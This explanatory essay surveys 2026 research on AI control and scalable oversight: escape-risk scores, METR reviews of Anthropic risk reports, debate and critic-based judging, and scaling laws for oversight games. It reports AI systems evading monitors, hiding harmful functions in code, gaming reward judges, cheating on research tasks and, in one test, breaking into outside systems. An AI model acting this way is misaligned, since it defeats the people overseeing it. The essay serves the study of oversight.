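The researchers measured these 13 aspects with 29 sets of tasks. They multiplied the three factors because a system needs all of them to escape control. The invented figures below show the effect, with each factor between 0 and 1.

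| Motive | Capability | Evasion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.032 |

Doubling capability doubles the score if nothing else changes, but better motives can more than offset that increase. The 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores look small partly because each is the product of three fractions, so a model with 0.55 on every factor would score only about 0.17. The score is not a probability, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control.

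To find out whether the score predicts anything, they tested the models on 400 simulated cases, such as undermining a rival agent or secretly pursuing a second goal. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model didn't notice. The correlation between models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

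This support is weaker than it seems, because a model fails a case only if it does harm and gets past a monitor, and the score is built from tests of those same abilities. The result shows that short, inexpensive tests can predict the results of long, elaborate ones, but not that either kind predicts what would happen outside a simulation. It is also based on only 13 models.

The scores didn't simply follow capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, mainly because it was worse at getting past monitoring. But when Huang and colleagues compared several of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, they found that reasoning raised both the models' capability and their misaligned motives. This comparison deserves more weight than one between companies because it is one of the few in which the developer and the basic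 model stay the same. However, it covers only one family of models and one way of making them more capable.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of mid-July 2026. It had called the risk very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. Anthropic based the August judgment on several claims, including that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what remained.

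Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

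Their review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

People might trust an AI system because it is honest, because it is monitored, or because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. METR's judgment rests mostly on the last reason, which stops applying once systems gain that ability. This is the clearest evidence in the 2026 record that control could get worse as capability rises, even though cheating rates show no such trend. It is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it concerns serious harm, which cheating rates don't measure.

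METR's earlier reviews relied on similar reasons. METR (2025) cited limited capabilities when it assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but nobody knew. This doesn't contradict the review, since it didn't happen in public use, but it shows that a few weeks without a known incident are weak evidence of safety.

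It is uncertain how much longer limited capability will keep the risk low. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) after a much closer examination, with access to extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

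## Can oversight improve as fast as capability?

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low mainly because the models couldn't do much harm. As models become able to do more harm, safety will depend more on checking them, even when the people checking understand less than the models do. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, human or machine, judge stronger systems. Most of these methods use AI to help with the checking.

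### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called *debate*. The furniture firm's managers could use it on the 40-page report that recommended moving the warehouse and never mentioned flooding:

1. One AI system argues for the move.
2. Another, usually a copy of the same model, argues against it.
3. They answer each other for a few rounds.
4. The managers decide which side won.
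5. If the systems are still in training, the winner gets the higher score, so its way of arguing becomes more likely.

The opponent can win by finding what the report left out, which lets the managers check a flood map without redoing the whole analysis. This works only if true arguments tend to beat false ones when the managers are judging. One known danger is an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the error in it.

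In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments in front of people with no expertise in them. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The readers had to pick the true statement out of two, and about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement, whether true or false.

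Debate helped, but more than four in ten readers still chose the false statement, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Groups did better, and with weighted votes their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models started with much more knowledge than the human readers, so they had less room to improve. Adding more AI judges didn't help significantly. In panels of similar models, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone incorrect judge did.

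### AI-assisted review

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a second copy of it criticised the solutions. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was right. The table shows how much better it judged than when it heard only the solver's defence, in points out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

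| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the solver solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique is nearly as good and takes less computing.

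Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but with a critic's help it became much better at judging a model that solved five in eight. Oversight can therefore still work across a wide gap in ability if a critic can point to something the judge can verify, such as an example that the answer doesn't fit. The managers could verify a claim about flooding in the same way, but not a claim that staff would be unhappy in the new town. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and that nobody knows whether the result holds for tasks without a definite answer.

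The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges scored about 3 points lower.

A judge is tested harder when its verdicts are used as the training score, because the model then learns whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

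Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward gaming. Adding a critic kept accuracy up for much longer and raised its peak from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that result and training without a critic. The solver gamed the reward faster when the judge was weaker, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

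In early experiments, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them in ways like this.

### What happens as the gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which one player tries to get past another's supervision, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess:

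chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Here S is the supervised system's skill at the game and O is the overseer's. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it is 1/11, or 9%.

Skill at a game doesn't always rise with general ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, which is encouraging. In a game about hiding harmful functions in computer code, extra ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. (Better attackers didn't hide the functions more cleverly, but more often wrote ones that worked.)

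Overseers can also try to cross a wide capability gap in steps. A trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Each step is easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every step has to succeed. The figures in the table are invented and assume that an overseer has a 400-point advantage at the game over a system of equal general ability.

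| Steps | Success across a gap of 400 points | Success across a gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

Steps help most when the gap is wide, but each step can fail, so using too many lowers the chance of success. Even with the best number of steps in the table, doubling the gap cuts the chance from 58% to 33%.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Because they come from role-play by models of early 2025, they are weak evidence of the odds of a real escape. The trend matters more than the exact rates. With a fixed method, oversight got worse as the gap grew,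 and some methods were far more robust than others.

AI companies may not be using these methods yet. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a leading company using such a protocol in production. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

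They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If the staff can't, work on that piece stops until they can. This would keep people's understanding from falling far behind the AI's work, but a company would lose some of the speed it bought AI to gain.

### Can AI do the safety work?

Developers hope oversight can keep up with capability by having AI do safety research as well. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls this the AI companies' main strategy for alignment and argues that it suits tasks with a numerical result anyone can check.

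Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents as researchers on ten problems, each a known failure in a small open model, such as deception, flattery or making up facts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

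On each test, a method scored the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of its scores across several tests. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 25% on another would score √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. If it closed 64% on one and nothing on the other, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

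The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

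That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues use it to argue that people should choose what to measure and agents should search for methods. The agents' computing cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is somewhat more capable. On an audit of the same ten failures, the model trained on this data scored 65%, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

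Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. They warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each trial take far longer. Alignment could then keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Some safety research has no score, so somebody has to judge, for example, whether a method that works on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI could make systematic errors in such work that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then be confident that their model was aligned when it was not.

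In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one part of this kind of judgment. They asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements with a partner and rate the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings clearly differed, and asked models which one in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and most models were close to that.

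Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could do as well as people.

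The test measures agreement with people, who can be wrong. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models got little time to think and no web search.

Models also have trouble writing good proposals of their own. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. The models took up the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the concrete approaches those researchers went on to use.

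### How fast is capability moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, although it is very unsure of that share. It rules out faster growth in compute as the cause.

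This was more than some specialists expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The earlier period in METR's estimate may have been unusually slow, and the index of tests may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Readers can't fully assess these weaknesses because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions and defends the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

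Nobody has a comparable figure for oversight. To get one, researchers would need to repeat the same tests of supervision every year, with new models as both supervisors and supervised. So far they have mostly run separate experiments with different tasks and judges. Even if oversight improves steadily, the doubled pace of AI progress is a problem, because a year-long safety study now ends after models have made what used to be two years of progress.

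Chen and colleagues showed that AI speeds up some safety work too. AI helps most where a program can score the result, which is also where capability is growing fastest. Oversight is therefore most likely to fall behind in work that only people can judge.

### Building systems that need less oversight

Developers could also narrow the gap between oversight and capability by building systems that are easier to supervise. In 2019 Eric Drexler described a future of *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems with limited jobs together do what one general agent might do. The furniture firm would have one service to forecast sales, another to compare suppliers and a third to check invoices. Each could have its own tests, and none would need access to both the firm's email account and its bank details.

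Separate services don't handle work that spans several of them. If a late timber delivery means that someone has to reschedule the workshop, warn three customers and renegotiate a payment, a general agent can do it all. With separate services, an employee has to coordinate them. The firm could write a program to do this automatically, but the combined system would then start to behave like the general agent it was meant to replace, and would need supervision as a whole.

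Another option is to keep the agent but have a system without goals check its actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

Even a good guardrail would block many harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, and let one harmful action through. A stricter threshold would block more of both. The guardrail also has to predict the consequences of actions about as well as the agent does. Anyone with such a predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would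 best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

Companies have started to change how they work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures don't require anyone to understand the model's work, so they should hold up better than a reviewer's judgment when the model is more capable than the reviewer.

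Outsiders have less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a company's own staff do. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's report on acceleration shows both the value and the limits of such access, since the public learned the conclusion but not most of the evidence.

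Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress probably isn't lost. The safety staff still get six weeks before the next run starts, in which agents like those of Chen and colleagues could work through their ten known failures twice, one at a time. But six weeks is very little time to deal with a failure that nobody has a test for.
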